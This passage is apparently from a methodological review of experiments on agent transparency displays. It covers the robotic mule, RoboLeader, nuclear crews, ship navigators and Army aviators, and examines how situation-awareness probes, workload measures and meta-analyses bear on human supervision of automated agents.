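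These two results are compatible. The status-only group did best at saying which resources were green, and the second group did best at saying which had fallen last. Differences like these can make the overall test significant even when no display is better in general. The groups' averages on the four probes were 0.78, 0.78 and 0.76, so the significant result does not support the prediction that awareness rises with each addition.

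The report claims partial support for the prediction in its results section, but its abstract states that the probes "failed to yield any significant differences among the conditions". The abstract still ends by saying that the displays have the potential to improve soldiers' awareness. A summary sentence in such a study may refer to only one of several tests, so readers need to check the scores for each probe.

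The extra information did not measurably increase workload. Average NASA-TLX ratings were 38, 37 and 41 out of 100. Trust rose during the session only in the second group, but the trust questionnaire was about automation in general rather than this robot.

Later experiments with the same robot, covered in the next section, gave mixed results. *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2015) found no benefit for awareness, but *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) found an effect.

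### The case for asking about displayed facts

Boyce and colleagues open their report with a soldier on patrol whose body-worn display starts to flash. The robot has information that mortar fire recently hit the path ahead and that a rock ledge protects another path. The soldier signals the squad to take the protected path, and they complete the mission safely. Here, the operator needs the very fact that the display shows. A researcher who excluded every probe about that fact would not measure whether the display serves its main purpose.

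This is a good argument for including the hazard probes, but not for using them to compare the displays. If an analysis of the soldier's decisions shows that hazards matter, that is enough to establish that a display without them is inadequate. The experiment adds the score of 0.84, which shows that students usually noticed and remembered the zones. With a cluttered map, they might have scored 0.50. Researchers should report such probes separately, as a check that people can read the new information.

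The students did not choose a path, so the study could not show whether the zones would have led anyone to a safer one.

Hiding the display can also bias a comparison against the richer one. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (De Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) describes a planning study by Walker and colleagues in which teams communicated by voice alone, by video or by data link. Scores on freeze probes fell as the medium became richer. The proposed explanation was that people with more support from their equipment had less need to remember things themselves.

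### Probes that every group can answer

A fairer probe has an answer that people can work out from any of the displays. Suppose the robot's communications icon has twice turned yellow and then green, and has just turned yellow again. The researcher asks whether the problem will probably pass as the robot moves on or last for the rest of the route. Students with only the status display can infer from the pattern that it will pass, while those shown the jamming zones can see where the jamming ends. If the second group does better, the zones have made it easier to reach an answer that both groups could work out.

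Such probes are hard to write. If the inference is too difficult, the status-only group will guess, and the probe will again favour the group that can see the answer. If it is too easy, everyone will get it right. The researcher can try each probe on people who have only the status display and keep the ones they answer better than chance but not perfectly.

Another option is to ask about a consequence that no display shows, such as whether a message sent in two minutes will get through. Students who see the jamming zones have to notice that the route is about to enter one and work out what this means for the message. They still have better information than the status-only group, but a higher score now shows that they can use it. The answer key has to come from rerunning the simulation, and people may answer wrongly because they don't understand radio jamming rather than because the display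 is poor.

A probe that compares two displays fairly can become unfair when a third display shows the answer. Operators using the first two displays have to infer the answer to "Will the battery be low at the end of the route?", while those using the third can read it from an icon. The researcher therefore has to check every probe against every screen in the study.

### Adding a control display

Besides giving more information, a richer display has more to look at, may seem more sophisticated, and may make people study the map for longer. To separate these effects from the effect of the information, a researcher can add a control display with the same amount of extra information, all of it irrelevant. For the robot, the control could show coloured zones marking areas that another unit has photographed, matching the hazard zones in number, size and brightness.

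Researchers in explainable AI have a similar control, the placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but provides no useful information about the system. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) notes that few studies use it. In one that did, people agreed with an AI classifier more often when given placebic explanations than when given none. Researchers who compare real explanations only with no explanation could mistake this effect for a benefit of the explanations' content.

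*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared placebic explanations, actionable ones (which gave new, usable information) and none. People were about equally satisfied with the two kinds of explanation, but those who received actionable ones scored higher on test puzzles. They did not score significantly higher than people who received no explanation, though the difference was close to the threshold. The placebic explanations may therefore have distracted people or wasted their time, which would make the actionable ones look better. This is the main risk of an irrelevant control, and a study that uses one should also keep a group with the basic display.

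If the question is how to present information rather than whether to include it, both displays can contain the same facts. Qu and colleagues did this when they compared augmented-reality glasses with a phone. To check whether the two seemed comparable to participants, they had them rate the amount of information on a scale where 50 meant just right. The average rating was 46 for the glasses and 45 for the phone. Workload, usability and navigation time did not differ significantly either. This is reassuring but not proof of equivalence, because a study with 15 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation. A study that gives everyone the same information also can't show whether that information is worth displaying.

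### When participants learn what the questions will be

Each student in the robot experiment answered 144 probes over six scenarios. By the end of the first scenario, they had seen every question three times and knew they would be asked to count the hazard zones. A student who would otherwise have ignored the number of zones had good reason to keep count from then on.

This learning, called sensitisation, can exaggerate the difference between displays. Students who had the zones could respond by watching them more closely, but the status-only group had no zones to watch. The richer display would then seem to improve awareness more than it would in ordinary work, where operators aren't questioned.

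People may also stop attending to anything the questions leave out. When Boyce and colleagues asked which parts of the display were useful, 12 of the 15 students in the third group named the current status icons and none named the projected ones. Boyce and colleagues suggest that people with a lot of information fall back on the basics, but the students may also have learned that no question required the projections.

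De Winter and colleagues report that Endsley argued that expecting questions helps people memorise and recall information. Endsley used this argument to defend freeze probes, but it also implies that probed participants may know more than they would otherwise. De Winter and colleagues ask whether the effort to memorise could use up memory that people need for the task.

Comparing answers from the first scenario with later ones can reveal sensitisation, though general practice will also improve scores. Averaging over all 18 times a question is asked hides any such change. A larger pool of questions reduces the problem. The inventory for nuclear control rooms mentioned earlier has 105 questions, and operators answer 12 of them at each pause. If 144 probes came from a pool of that size, each question would come up about 1.4 times per person instead of 18, but the results for any one question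 would be much less precise.

A more direct test is to leave half of each display group unprobed until the end and then give everyone the same unexpected event. If the richer display helps only the people who answered probes during the task, the probes probably created the benefit. This design doubles the number of groups, so it suits a large study or a separate check on a set of probes that others will reuse.

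### Unexpected faults as a second outcome

Probe scores cannot replace measuring whether people catch an agent's mistakes. In an experiment by de Winter and colleagues, 86 people watched six dials and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank and they wrote down the state of the dials. The accuracy of their answers was only weakly related to how many crossings they detected. Noticing a pointer cross a line does not require remembering where it was, so the link may be stronger in tasks that involve planning. De Winter and colleagues also cite a driving-simulator study of 190 people in which probe scores correlated at 0.44 with avoiding crashes.

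In the robot experiment, a researcher could make the robot leave its planned route without warning and record whether and how quickly each student reports it. The fault has to be visible on every display. If the robot's communications icon stayed green inside a jamming zone, only students whose display showed the zone could notice the contradiction, so the new measure would again favor the display that shows the answer. As in the cockpit studies, each person may provide only one clean result.

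### Letting each person use both displays

Boyce and colleagues regard their sample as too small and suggest that each participant could have used more than one display. Such within-person designs are efficient because they remove stable differences between people, such as memory. If N people in two separate groups would be enough to detect a given difference, the number needed when everyone uses both displays is roughly

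N × (1 − r)/2

where r is the correlation between a person's scores on the two displays. With r = 0.5, 15 people could do the work of 60.

The drawback of having each person use both displays is that they carry over what they learn from the first to the second. A student who has seen the robot lose communications inside jamming zones will understand a yellow icon better when the display no longer shows the zones. This makes the basic display look more informative than it would be to a newcomer. Having half the participants start with each display balances out general practice, but it does not remove this carryover if it is stronger in one order than the other. The researcher should therefore also compare the displays using only the results from each person's first display. If this comparison clearly differs from the overall one, it is safer to rely on, although it is less precise. Each person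 also needs a different set of routes for each display, or they will remember where the hazards were.

### Fixing the probes and the analysis in advance

Boyce and colleagues changed their set of probes after starting the analysis. The three-group comparison included a probe about which resources fell last. For the comparison of the second and third groups, they dropped that probe and restored the one about stops. They reported each change and gave statistical reasons for it. Removing the hazard probes also worked against their prediction.

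Researchers can avoid having to defend such changes by planning the analysis before they collect data. They sort the probes into those whose answers every display shows, those whose answers people can infer from any display, and those whose answers only the richer display shows. They then name the inference probes as the main outcome and decide how to score "I don't know" and what to do if the groups' variances differ. This plan leaves them less flexibility, because a confusing probe has to stay in the main analysis. A pilot study with people who will not take part in the experiment can catch most of these probes, and researchers can still report a second analysis without the bad probe if they clearly label it as unplanned.

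## Experiments with simulated military robots and planning agents

Most of the early experiments on displays built around the SAT model came from the US Army Research Laboratory. DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, once counted only five studies that had varied how transparent an agent was. The five included experiments with the robotic mule, a route planner called RoboLeader, and an agent that plans missions for several unmanned vehicles.

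The mule experiments tested what people knew about the robot. In the RoboLeader experiments, people answered questions about their surroundings and their route but not about RoboLeader. The published summary of the planning-agent studies includes no awareness scores.

### Four displays for the robotic mule

Each student in the experiment by Boyce and colleagues saw only one version of the mule's display. In their 2017 experiment, Selkowitz and colleagues had 60 participants each use four versions, in an order that varied between people. Participants monitored the mule through its display and watched a virtual environment for threats.

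| Display | What it showed |
|---|---|
| State | The mule's location, goal and resource levels, its picture of the surroundings and the squad, and the strongest current influence on its reasoning |
| State and reasons | The same, plus the main motive behind its actions and plans |
| State, reasons and projections | The same, plus predicted outcomes, such as resource use and time to the destination |
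| All of these and uncertainty | The same, plus auras around some icons to show how uncertain the information was |

Participants answered SAGAT-style questions about the mule. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, they predicted its future state better with projections than with either simpler display. They also understood its reasoning better with projections than with state and reasons alone. Showing uncertainty as well did not improve either score further. Perception scores did not differ significantly, but all four displays showed the mule's state, so the experiment could not test whether that information helps perception.

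The choice of display had a modest effect on comprehension, accounting for about 6 or 7% of the variation in scores. The paper gives two η² values for this effect, 0.061 and 0.066, without explaining the difference. It gives no effect size for projection. The effect on trust was larger (η² = 0.097), and trust was highest when the display showed projections but not uncertainty. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) had already reported that people kept track of the mule best when its display included predictions.

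Neither study found a difference in workload, but in 2017 Selkowitz and colleagues found more "cognitive processing" with the fuller displays. Researchers often infer such processing from eye movements. People may therefore have put more thought into the fuller displays without feeling that the task was harder.

Showing the mule's motive did not improve comprehension, which is surprising because the motive is the reason for its behaviour. The state display may already have named the strongest influence on the mule's reasoning, so adding the motive changed less than the SAT levels suggest. A motive such as saving time may also mean little to people who cannot see the gains and losses the mule predicts. Someone who sees that it will arrive early with a low battery can tell that it is using up charge to save time. Participants may also have been too busy looking for threats to look at the motive.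 Researchers could test this last explanation by using eye tracking to compare the answers of participants who looked at the motive with those of participants who did not.

The evidence on comprehension is also weaker than the evidence on projection. The paper reports a gain in comprehension over the display with state and reasons, but not over the state display. If projections help people understand the mule's reasons, comprehension should be higher than with either of those displays, so an unusually low score with state and reasons may explain part of the result. The projection result has a different weakness, which is that the display showed the mule's predicted resource use and arrival time, so people could have answered any questions about these from memory without predicting anything themselves.

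### RoboLeader and the acceptance of bad advice

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments with RoboLeader. Participants supervised a simulated convoy made up of their own vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. Whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard, RoboLeader suggested a detour, which participants could accept or reject. They also watched camera feeds for threats and read messages from their command, some of which reported that a hazard on the original route had cleared.

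Each experiment had 60 participants, 20 in each of three groups. Everyone completed three half-hour missions, during which RoboLeader made 18 suggestions, six of them wrong. Participants had all the information they needed to spot the wrong ones. The groups differed in what RoboLeader told them:

- The **no-reason** group received only the suggestion.
- The **reason** group also learned why RoboLeader suggested the detour, for example because of dense fog ahead.
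- The **reason-and-time** group also learned how long ago RoboLeader had received the information, for example one hour ago.

In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the original route. In the second, it showed hazards on both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons covered both routes and how it had weighed each hazard. Wright and colleagues treated accepting a wrong suggestion as a sign of complacency. The table gives group averages.

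| Map | Measure | No reason | Reason | Reason and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original route only | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| | Perception score | 1.35 | 0.10 | 3.85 |
| | Comprehension score | 11.40 | 13.15 | 11.20 |
| | Projection score | 1.90 | 3.85 | 6.15 |
| Both routes | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| | Perception score | 1.60 | 2.25 | 1.55 |
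| | Comprehension score | 14.80 | 13.20 | 15.20 |
| | Projection score | 2.90 | 0.45 | 2.00 |

When participants knew only about their original route, giving them a reason cut wrong acceptances by about two-thirds (p = 0.001). Adding the time of the report removed most of that benefit (p = 0.016). Wright and colleagues think participants deferred to RoboLeader because they found the time ambiguous. This is plausible, but nobody asked participants what they thought an old report meant. Some might instead have deferred because they took the time as evidence of careful record-keeping.

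When hazards were shown on both routes, the groups did not differ significantly in how many wrong suggestions they accepted. The no-reason group accepted one on average, compared with 3.25 in the first experiment. A better map seems to have protected people from bad advice at least as well as an explanation did, although the two experiments had different participants.

Awareness scores did not follow the same pattern as decisions. In the first experiment, the reason-and-time group scored significantly higher on perception than the reason group (p = 0.019), even though it accepted more bad advice. Wright and colleagues suggest that its members neglected the route decisions and had more time to look around. Projection scores rose with the amount of information (p = 0.041 for the trend), but comprehension scores did not differ significantly. In the second experiment, there were no significant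 differences at any level of awareness.

These null results do not rule out a useful effect. In the first experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of a reason on comprehension runs from a loss of about 0.7 points to a gain of 4.2.

### Questions about trucks

The RoboLeader probes arrived as messages from command while the mission continued, with six each for perception, comprehension and projection in every mission. For perception, command asked questions such as "How many Dump trucks have you passed?" For comprehension, it asked why the convoy was on its current route, and participants selected the hazards they were avoiding. For projection, participants rated on a four-point scale how safe the route would be. The printed answer key lists "2 Male Civilians" as the correct answer to one perception question, although the options are all vehicles or objects.

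None of these questions concerned RoboLeader's state, reasoning or next suggestion. The comprehension question comes closest, because someone who accepts a detour and can name the hazard it avoids probably also knows why RoboLeader suggested it. But a participant could answer it from the map without reading RoboLeader's message. The scores therefore measure awareness of the convoy's situation, and participants could have become more aware of RoboLeader without the scores showing it.

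A better probe would have tested whether participants knew what information RoboLeader was using. Suppose command reports that the fog has cleared, but RoboLeader still recommends avoiding the area. The researcher could ask, "Is RoboLeader's suggestion based on fog that is still there?" Participants who know that the information is outdated have a good reason to reject the suggestion, while those who reject it without knowing this may just distrust RoboLeader in general.

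Comparing awareness across the two experiments is also risky. Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, reports that the fuller map improved comprehension for the no-reason and reason-and-time groups but not for the reason group. This could mean that a clear reason makes up for a poor map. But part of the apparent improvement may come from the scoring, because the highest individual comprehension score was 18 in the first experiment and 25 in the second, which suggests that more points were available in the second.

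Rated workload did not differ significantly in either experiment. In the second, participants who received reasons had smaller pupils than those who did not (p = 0.045), which Wright and colleagues interpret as lower workload. But the reason-and-time group found an average of 40 targets in the camera feeds, compared with 48 for the reason group (p = 0.052). The longer messages may have taken attention from the camera feeds without making the job feel harder.

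Trust ratings would have been a poor guide to which message to use. In the first experiment, trust was lowest in the reason group, which made the best decisions, and highest in the reason-and-time group. Access to reasons may have made people appropriately more critical of an agent that was wrong a third of the time.

### Choosing between an agent's plans

Two related experiments used an agent that planned missions for several unmanned vehicles. The agent proposed which vehicles to send and by which routes, and college students reviewed the plans and decided which to carry out. Mercado and colleagues (2016) compared three displays, which showed basic plan information alone, that information with the agent's reasoning, or both with the agent's projections and their uncertainty. Students were best at accepting the agent's correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones with the fullest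 display. The added information did not slow them down or increase the workload they reported.

Stowers and colleagues (2020) repeated the study with a revised screen and showed uncertainty separately from the other projections. All three displays included the agent's reasoning. One added projections, and another added both projections and uncertainty. Performance was again best with the most information, and workload did not increase, but this time students took longer to respond. The new layout, which put most of the information in a separate area below the map, may have contributed to the delay. Mercado and colleagues had used text, a pie chart and changes to the vehicles' appearance on the map.

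For both studies, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports performance, trust, workload and changes in response times, but no measure of awareness. It still suggests that the displays may work by helping people and agents form a shared mental model. The reported results cannot test that explanation, because students could have made better decisions without understanding the agent any better.

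For example, suppose most of the agent's bad plans come with high uncertainty. One student might learn to reject uncertain plans without understanding why the agent made them. Another might read the agent's reasons and notice that it had overlooked something. Both would make good decisions in the experiment, but only the second would be likely to catch a bad plan that came with low uncertainty.

A researcher could tell them apart by asking operators, after some decisions, which consideration most influenced the agent's plan. Another test would include bad plans that the agent presents with low uncertainty. If the main purpose is to choose a display for the same kind of mission, though, decision quality is more relevant than a probe score. The lack of awareness data matters when someone uses these studies to claim that operators understood the agent, or to predict how they would handle a new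 kind of failure.

The planning studies and the mule experiment also had different results for showing uncertainty. Students in the planning studies chose best when they could see it, but it did not improve people's awareness of the mule. The difference may come from the tasks. Uncertainty matters when someone has to decide whether to accept a plan, whereas the mule's observers only had to monitor it and answer questions.

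### Reviewing the mission afterwards

An operator can also learn about an agent between missions. Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, had 66 people supervise two simulated ground vehicles that drove themselves but sometimes needed help. After the first run, each person reviewed four episodes from it in one of three ways:

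- Some used the spectator interface, a replay that used colours to show whether each vehicle was driving itself, slowing, stopped or under human control. It also highlighted hazards and showed the person's own steering and pedal use.
- Others watched an ordinary screen recording.
- The rest listened to a description of what they should have done and what they did.

Everyone then completed a second run. Each run paused five times, and each pause included one SAGAT question per awareness level for each vehicle, giving a maximum score of 30. The average score rose from 22 to 24 (p = 0.05). The study had no group without a review, so the increase may be due to practice alone.

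The type of review made no detectable difference (p = 0.64). Awareness scores improved by an average of 19% with the spectator interface, 10% with the recording and 20% with the spoken description. According to the abstract, however, the interface "led to more improvement in the subjects' SA over the other conditions". This claim is based on the 28 people who had scored below average in the first run. Their scores improved by an average of 72% with the interface, 22% with the recording and 42% with the description, but these differences were not significant either (p = 0.10).

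Percentages also exaggerate gains from a low starting point. Five more correct answers are a 50% improvement for someone who started with 10, but a 25% improvement for someone who started with 20. The number of extra correct answers would be a fairer measure. Dallas and colleagues also added the scores for the three levels together, so their results cannot show whether people became better at perceiving, comprehending or predicting what the vehicles did. They report no workload ratings.

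### Supervising two agents at once

*The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied people working with more than one agent. One agent recommended which unmanned vehicle to send on a search, and the other kept a ship on a planned path. In the first experiment, 12 undergraduates worked with either one agent at a time or two at once, with the same total number of tasks.

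Supervising two agents at once raised the average NASA-TLX workload rating from 40 to 48 and lowered self-rated awareness on SART from 25 to 17. The SART score was 15 when the two agents were of different types and 18 when they were of the same type.

These SART scores are weak evidence that people knew less about the agents. Because SART subtracts the demands of the situation, a second agent can lower the score by adding to those demands, even if the person understands as much as before. Probes about each agent would show whether people had lost track of one.

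The second experiment gave 22 undergraduates displays with or without the agents' reasoning. For the vehicle, the reasoning display showed how the assistant had calculated its scores. For the ship, it showed an analysis of abnormal readings to help with diagnosis. When the reasoning was shown, average NASA-TLX ratings fell from 42 to 36, SART rose from 17 to 23, and accuracy improved from about 75% to 82%.

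This is the only experiment here in which more information clearly reduced rated workload, probably because the displays did some of the participants' work for them. Without the vehicle assistant's calculations, participants who wanted to check a recommendation had to do the arithmetic themselves from the formulas they were given. The improvement in accuracy is good evidence that the displays were useful, but it doesn't establish that people understood the agents better, because a person can copy a calculated score or a diagnosis without knowing how the agent uses it.

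### Which information helped which kind of awareness

The mule experiment is the only one of these that varied an agent's live display and tested people's awareness of the agent at each level separately. The others mainly show how the same kinds of information affected decisions.

| Information added | Effect on awareness of the agent | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | No reported gain for the mule | Fewer wrong acceptances from RoboLeader when the map was limited; higher accuracy with Xu and colleagues' two agents |
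| Projections | Better prediction of the mule's future state, and probably better comprehension of its reasoning | Better choices between plans, though Mercado and colleagues added uncertainty at the same time |
| Uncertainty | No further gain for the mule | Best choices between plans, but slower responses than with less information |

These experiments give some evidence that showing an agent's projections helps operators anticipate its behaviour. The evidence for showing its reasons comes more from operators' decisions than from measures of their comprehension, and the RoboLeader results suggest keeping those reasons short and unambiguous.

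It remains unclear whether projections need reasons alongside them, because the displays for the mule and the planning agent added projections only to screens that already showed reasons. A fairer test would also include a display with state and projections but no reasons. If people understood the mule equally well with that display, designers could leave out the reasons and save operators some reading. If comprehension fell, it would show that people need the reasons to make sense of the projections.

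## Experiments with trained operators, and what the reviews conclude

Students took part in most of the experiments with simulated military robots and planning agents. Professionals may respond differently to the same displays. They may need the extra information less, because they know their work well enough to infer much of what an agent is doing, or they may make better use of it. Three research programmes have tested displays on nuclear operators, ship's navigators and Army aviators, and reached conflicting conclusions.

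### Nuclear operators with two kinds of automation

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) describes three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. In the first two, the automation worked on individual components and included controllers, protective functions and interlocks, which block unsafe actions. The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the component concerned, and dedicated screens gave more detail. Crews also received spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing.

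Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) report in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* that crews using these displays responded faster to disturbances, detected more process deviations and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up. They also rated their tasks as less complex. Their self-rated awareness on SART did not change in the first experiment, in which the messages named the failed equipment but not the cause. It rose in the second, in which some messages also gave the cause.

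In the third experiment, an agent ran the whole procedure for starting a cold plant. Two extra displays showed which part of the procedure it was carrying out, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. Without these displays, operators had to infer the state of the plant from its readings. The displays made no detectable difference to awareness, workload or goal achievement, but crews who had them detected fewer process deviations and checked plant information less often. The missed deviations suggest that those checks were still needed.

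*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites this experiment as a case in which information about automation overloaded operators and distracted them from their core tasks. That is plausible, since operators who are reading about the agent have less time to watch the plant. But the third experiment differed from the others in several ways. The automation was an agent instead of a set of components, the new information appeared only on separate screens, and the researchers measured awareness with the Process Overview Measure instead of SART. If that measure covered only the plant, as its name suggests, crews could have learned more about the agent without scoring higher.

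Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that the benefits are established for component-level automation, but they warn developers not to assume that these benefits extend to agents.

### Navigators interpreting a ship's decisions

The ship's collision-avoidance system described earlier is an agent in this sense, and its displays did improve awareness. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asked 34 navigators to interpret the system's information in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The four versions of the display differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input.

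Awareness improved with transparency, and mental workload did not increase. However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning. How much this delay matters depends on the job. The ship's display plots manoeuvres in six-minute steps, so a supervisor usually has a few seconds to spare, but a pilot close to the ground may not. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in using such displays for time-critical work.

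Complex traffic lowered navigators' awareness, raised their workload and slowed their comprehension, whichever display they had. The exception was their comprehension of the system's reasoning, which did not decline in complex traffic when the display was more transparent. Supervisors most need help understanding that reasoning in complex traffic, because the reason for a turn is harder to infer when several vessels are close.

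However, as in the early robot experiment, only the fuller displays contained the answers to some questions, and reading a reason takes about the same effort in busy traffic as in quiet traffic. The experiment is good evidence that navigators could find and understand the information. Testing whether they would also catch more of the system's mistakes requires situations in which the system is wrong and the navigator can intervene.

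### Army aviators and a workload panel

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, concluded that transparency did harm. They tested 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. In a desktop simulation, each aviator had to turn off warning lights, retune radios, keep a moving circle on a target and balance fuel tanks, all at once. An automated assistant could take over any of these tasks when the aviator's workload, estimated from a model of the tasks' demands, was too high, and return it when workload was too low.

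Every aviator completed four ten-minute runs, which combined two displays with two ways of handing over tasks. The transparent display had a panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the assistant would act, and it let aviators adjust how the assistant made decisions. The "opaque" display lacked this panel but kept the switches for automating each task, so some of the automation was still visible. With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handoffs, the assistant made the handoff itself.

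Vogl and colleagues report that the transparent display raised workload (p = 0.002, η² = 0.35) and that comprehension and projection were better without it (p = 0.005, η² = 0.29). They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default for Army aviation. Their own averages contradict much of this. In the table below, higher awareness and performance scores are better, and the performance scores omit the minus signs that Vogl and colleagues added for their analysis.

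| Measure | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |

Rated workload was almost the same with and without the panel (p = 0.765). The p-value of 0.002 comes from a joint test of ten measures, which can show that the two displays produced different patterns of results but not which was more demanding. When Vogl and colleagues tested the measures one by one, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed significantly between displays, and both were better with the panel. Unless the published averages are wrong, they don't support the claim that transparency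 increased workload.

The awareness result has a similar problem, because its p-value of 0.005 also comes from a joint test of ten measures, including eye movements and self-ratings. Comprehension was indeed lower with the panel, mainly when handoffs were forced. But projection averaged 0.63 with the panel and 0.29 without it (p < 0.001), the opposite of what the report's summary claims.

This is not good evidence for the panel either, because of the questions used. The report's example of a projection question is how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt. These prompts were part of the experiment and came every 30 seconds. An aviator who answered correctly was keeping track of the prompts, which does not show whether they knew what the assistant would do next.

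The example comprehension question asked which tasks had been automated at any point in the previous round. It tests memory of what the assistant did, not understanding of why. It is also easier after voluntary handoffs, because people tend to remember handoffs they made themselves, and an aviator who automated nothing has none to remember. In the voluntary runs, aviators used automation for an average of only 15% of the time without the panel and 9% with it. The standard deviations were about twice these averages, so many aviators probably used it very little. This may explain part of the large comprehension advantage of voluntary handoffs (0.84 compared with 0.64).

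The experiment therefore suggests that a panel about the operator's workload can make it harder for the operator to track which tasks an assistant has taken over, at least when the assistant acts without asking. It does not refute the idea that operators benefit from seeing an agent's reasoning and plans.

Hiding automation by default also has risks that a ten-minute simulation may not reveal. Skraaning and colleagues discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a system that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing assumed that pilots would never need to deal with this system, so the cockpit did not show when it was active and the flight crew manual did not mention it. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered the system, and the pilots struggled against automation they could not see. Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that all automation should be visible.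 Electronic stability control in cars, for example, saves lives without showing drivers how it works. The 737 MAX pilots needed information about their system because they were expected to intervene when it failed.

### From five studies to seventeen

Early reviews had little evidence on awareness. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for DST Group, covered five studies, only one of which measured it. Bhaskara found that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved operators' decisions, but that adding still more information sometimes made those decisions worse.

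Two reviews followed in 2020, each covering five studies. Bhaskara and two colleagues found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately, and possible evidence that it improves awareness. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi and Greg Jamieson were more doubtful, finding that researchers interpreted the SAT model differently, so that displays supposedly at the same level contained different information, and that similar studies produced inconsistent results. Skraaning and colleagues made the same criticism that year and described the few significant effects on awareness as weak.

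The 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues was broader and more favourable. They searched for experiments in safety-critical fields, whatever model of transparency these used, and narrowed 1,575 papers down to 17. Nine of the 17 measured awareness. The results varied with the operator's role:

| Operator's role | Studies | Performance | Awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging an agent's proposals | 6 | More accurate decisions in three studies | One study, with conflicting results | No change |
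| Supervising and intervening | 5 | Mostly better, but worse in the third nuclear experiment | Better or unchanged | Often lower, higher in one study |
| Monitoring only | 6 | Rarely measured | Mixed | Mixed |

Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency has a promising effect on awareness and performance, without added workload, when people judge proposals or supervise. The table supports this for performance. For awareness, it supports this only for supervision, because just one study measured the awareness of people judging proposals, and it found an improvement on SAGAT but none on SART. Van de Merwe and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that this is too little evidence to draw a conclusion from, but they do not mention this limitation in their abstract.

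The review is also a limited guide to professional work. Twelve of the 17 studies (71%) used people who were not experts in the task, typically students. Only four used experts, and in two of these the experts were ordinary car drivers. The search excluded technical reports, which may have made the results look more favourable if studies that find no effect are less likely to reach a journal. Some studies reported too few figures for van de Merwe and colleagues to combine the results statistically, so they could count the studies that found an effect but could not estimate its average size.

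### Meta-analyses of performance

In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies of task performance and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Transparency may still have a modest average benefit, since ten inconsistent studies may be too few to reveal one. In a talk about the work for TorCHI, Toronto's human-computer interaction group, Rajabiyazdi said that different ways of applying transparency had led to contradictory results even in similar contexts. If so, even an average from many more studies would be a poor guide to how a particular display affects performance.

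Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) take a more positive view in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an experiment with 131 students, cites their work among reviews that link transparency to more accurate use of automation, with no increase in decision time or workload.

The two meta-analyses may differ partly because "performance" covers several measures, such as accuracy in accepting and rejecting advice, or detecting faults in a plant. Accuracy can also mislead. The 2024 paper describes earlier experiments in which transparency made people more inclined to agree with an agent, so they accepted more of its good advice but improved less at rejecting its bad advice. In one experiment, they became worse at rejecting bad advice.

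Suppose an agent is right in 75 of 100 cases. With a basic display, operators accept 80% of its correct proposals and reject 60% of its wrong ones, so they make 75 correct decisions. With a fuller display, they accept 90% of the correct proposals but reject only 50% of the wrong ones, so they make 80 correct decisions. The fuller display would score better in a meta-analysis of accuracy, but with it operators accept 12 or 13 wrong proposals instead of 10. It is therefore worse if their main job is to catch the agent's mistakes.

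A more recent meta-analysis, Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025), combined studies of automation that shifts tasks between people and machines, as the aviators' assistant did. This automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. These results support using such assistants but do not establish how much an assistant should show about its decisions.

### How well awareness scores predict performance

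Endsley's count of 47 studies shows that awareness scores can predict performance, but Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues found in a meta-analysis that the link is generally weak.

In the nuclear experiments, measuring only awareness would have missed both a benefit and a harm to performance. Crews in the first experiment performed better but did not rate their awareness any higher. In the third, crews detected fewer deviations, although their awareness scores had not changed.

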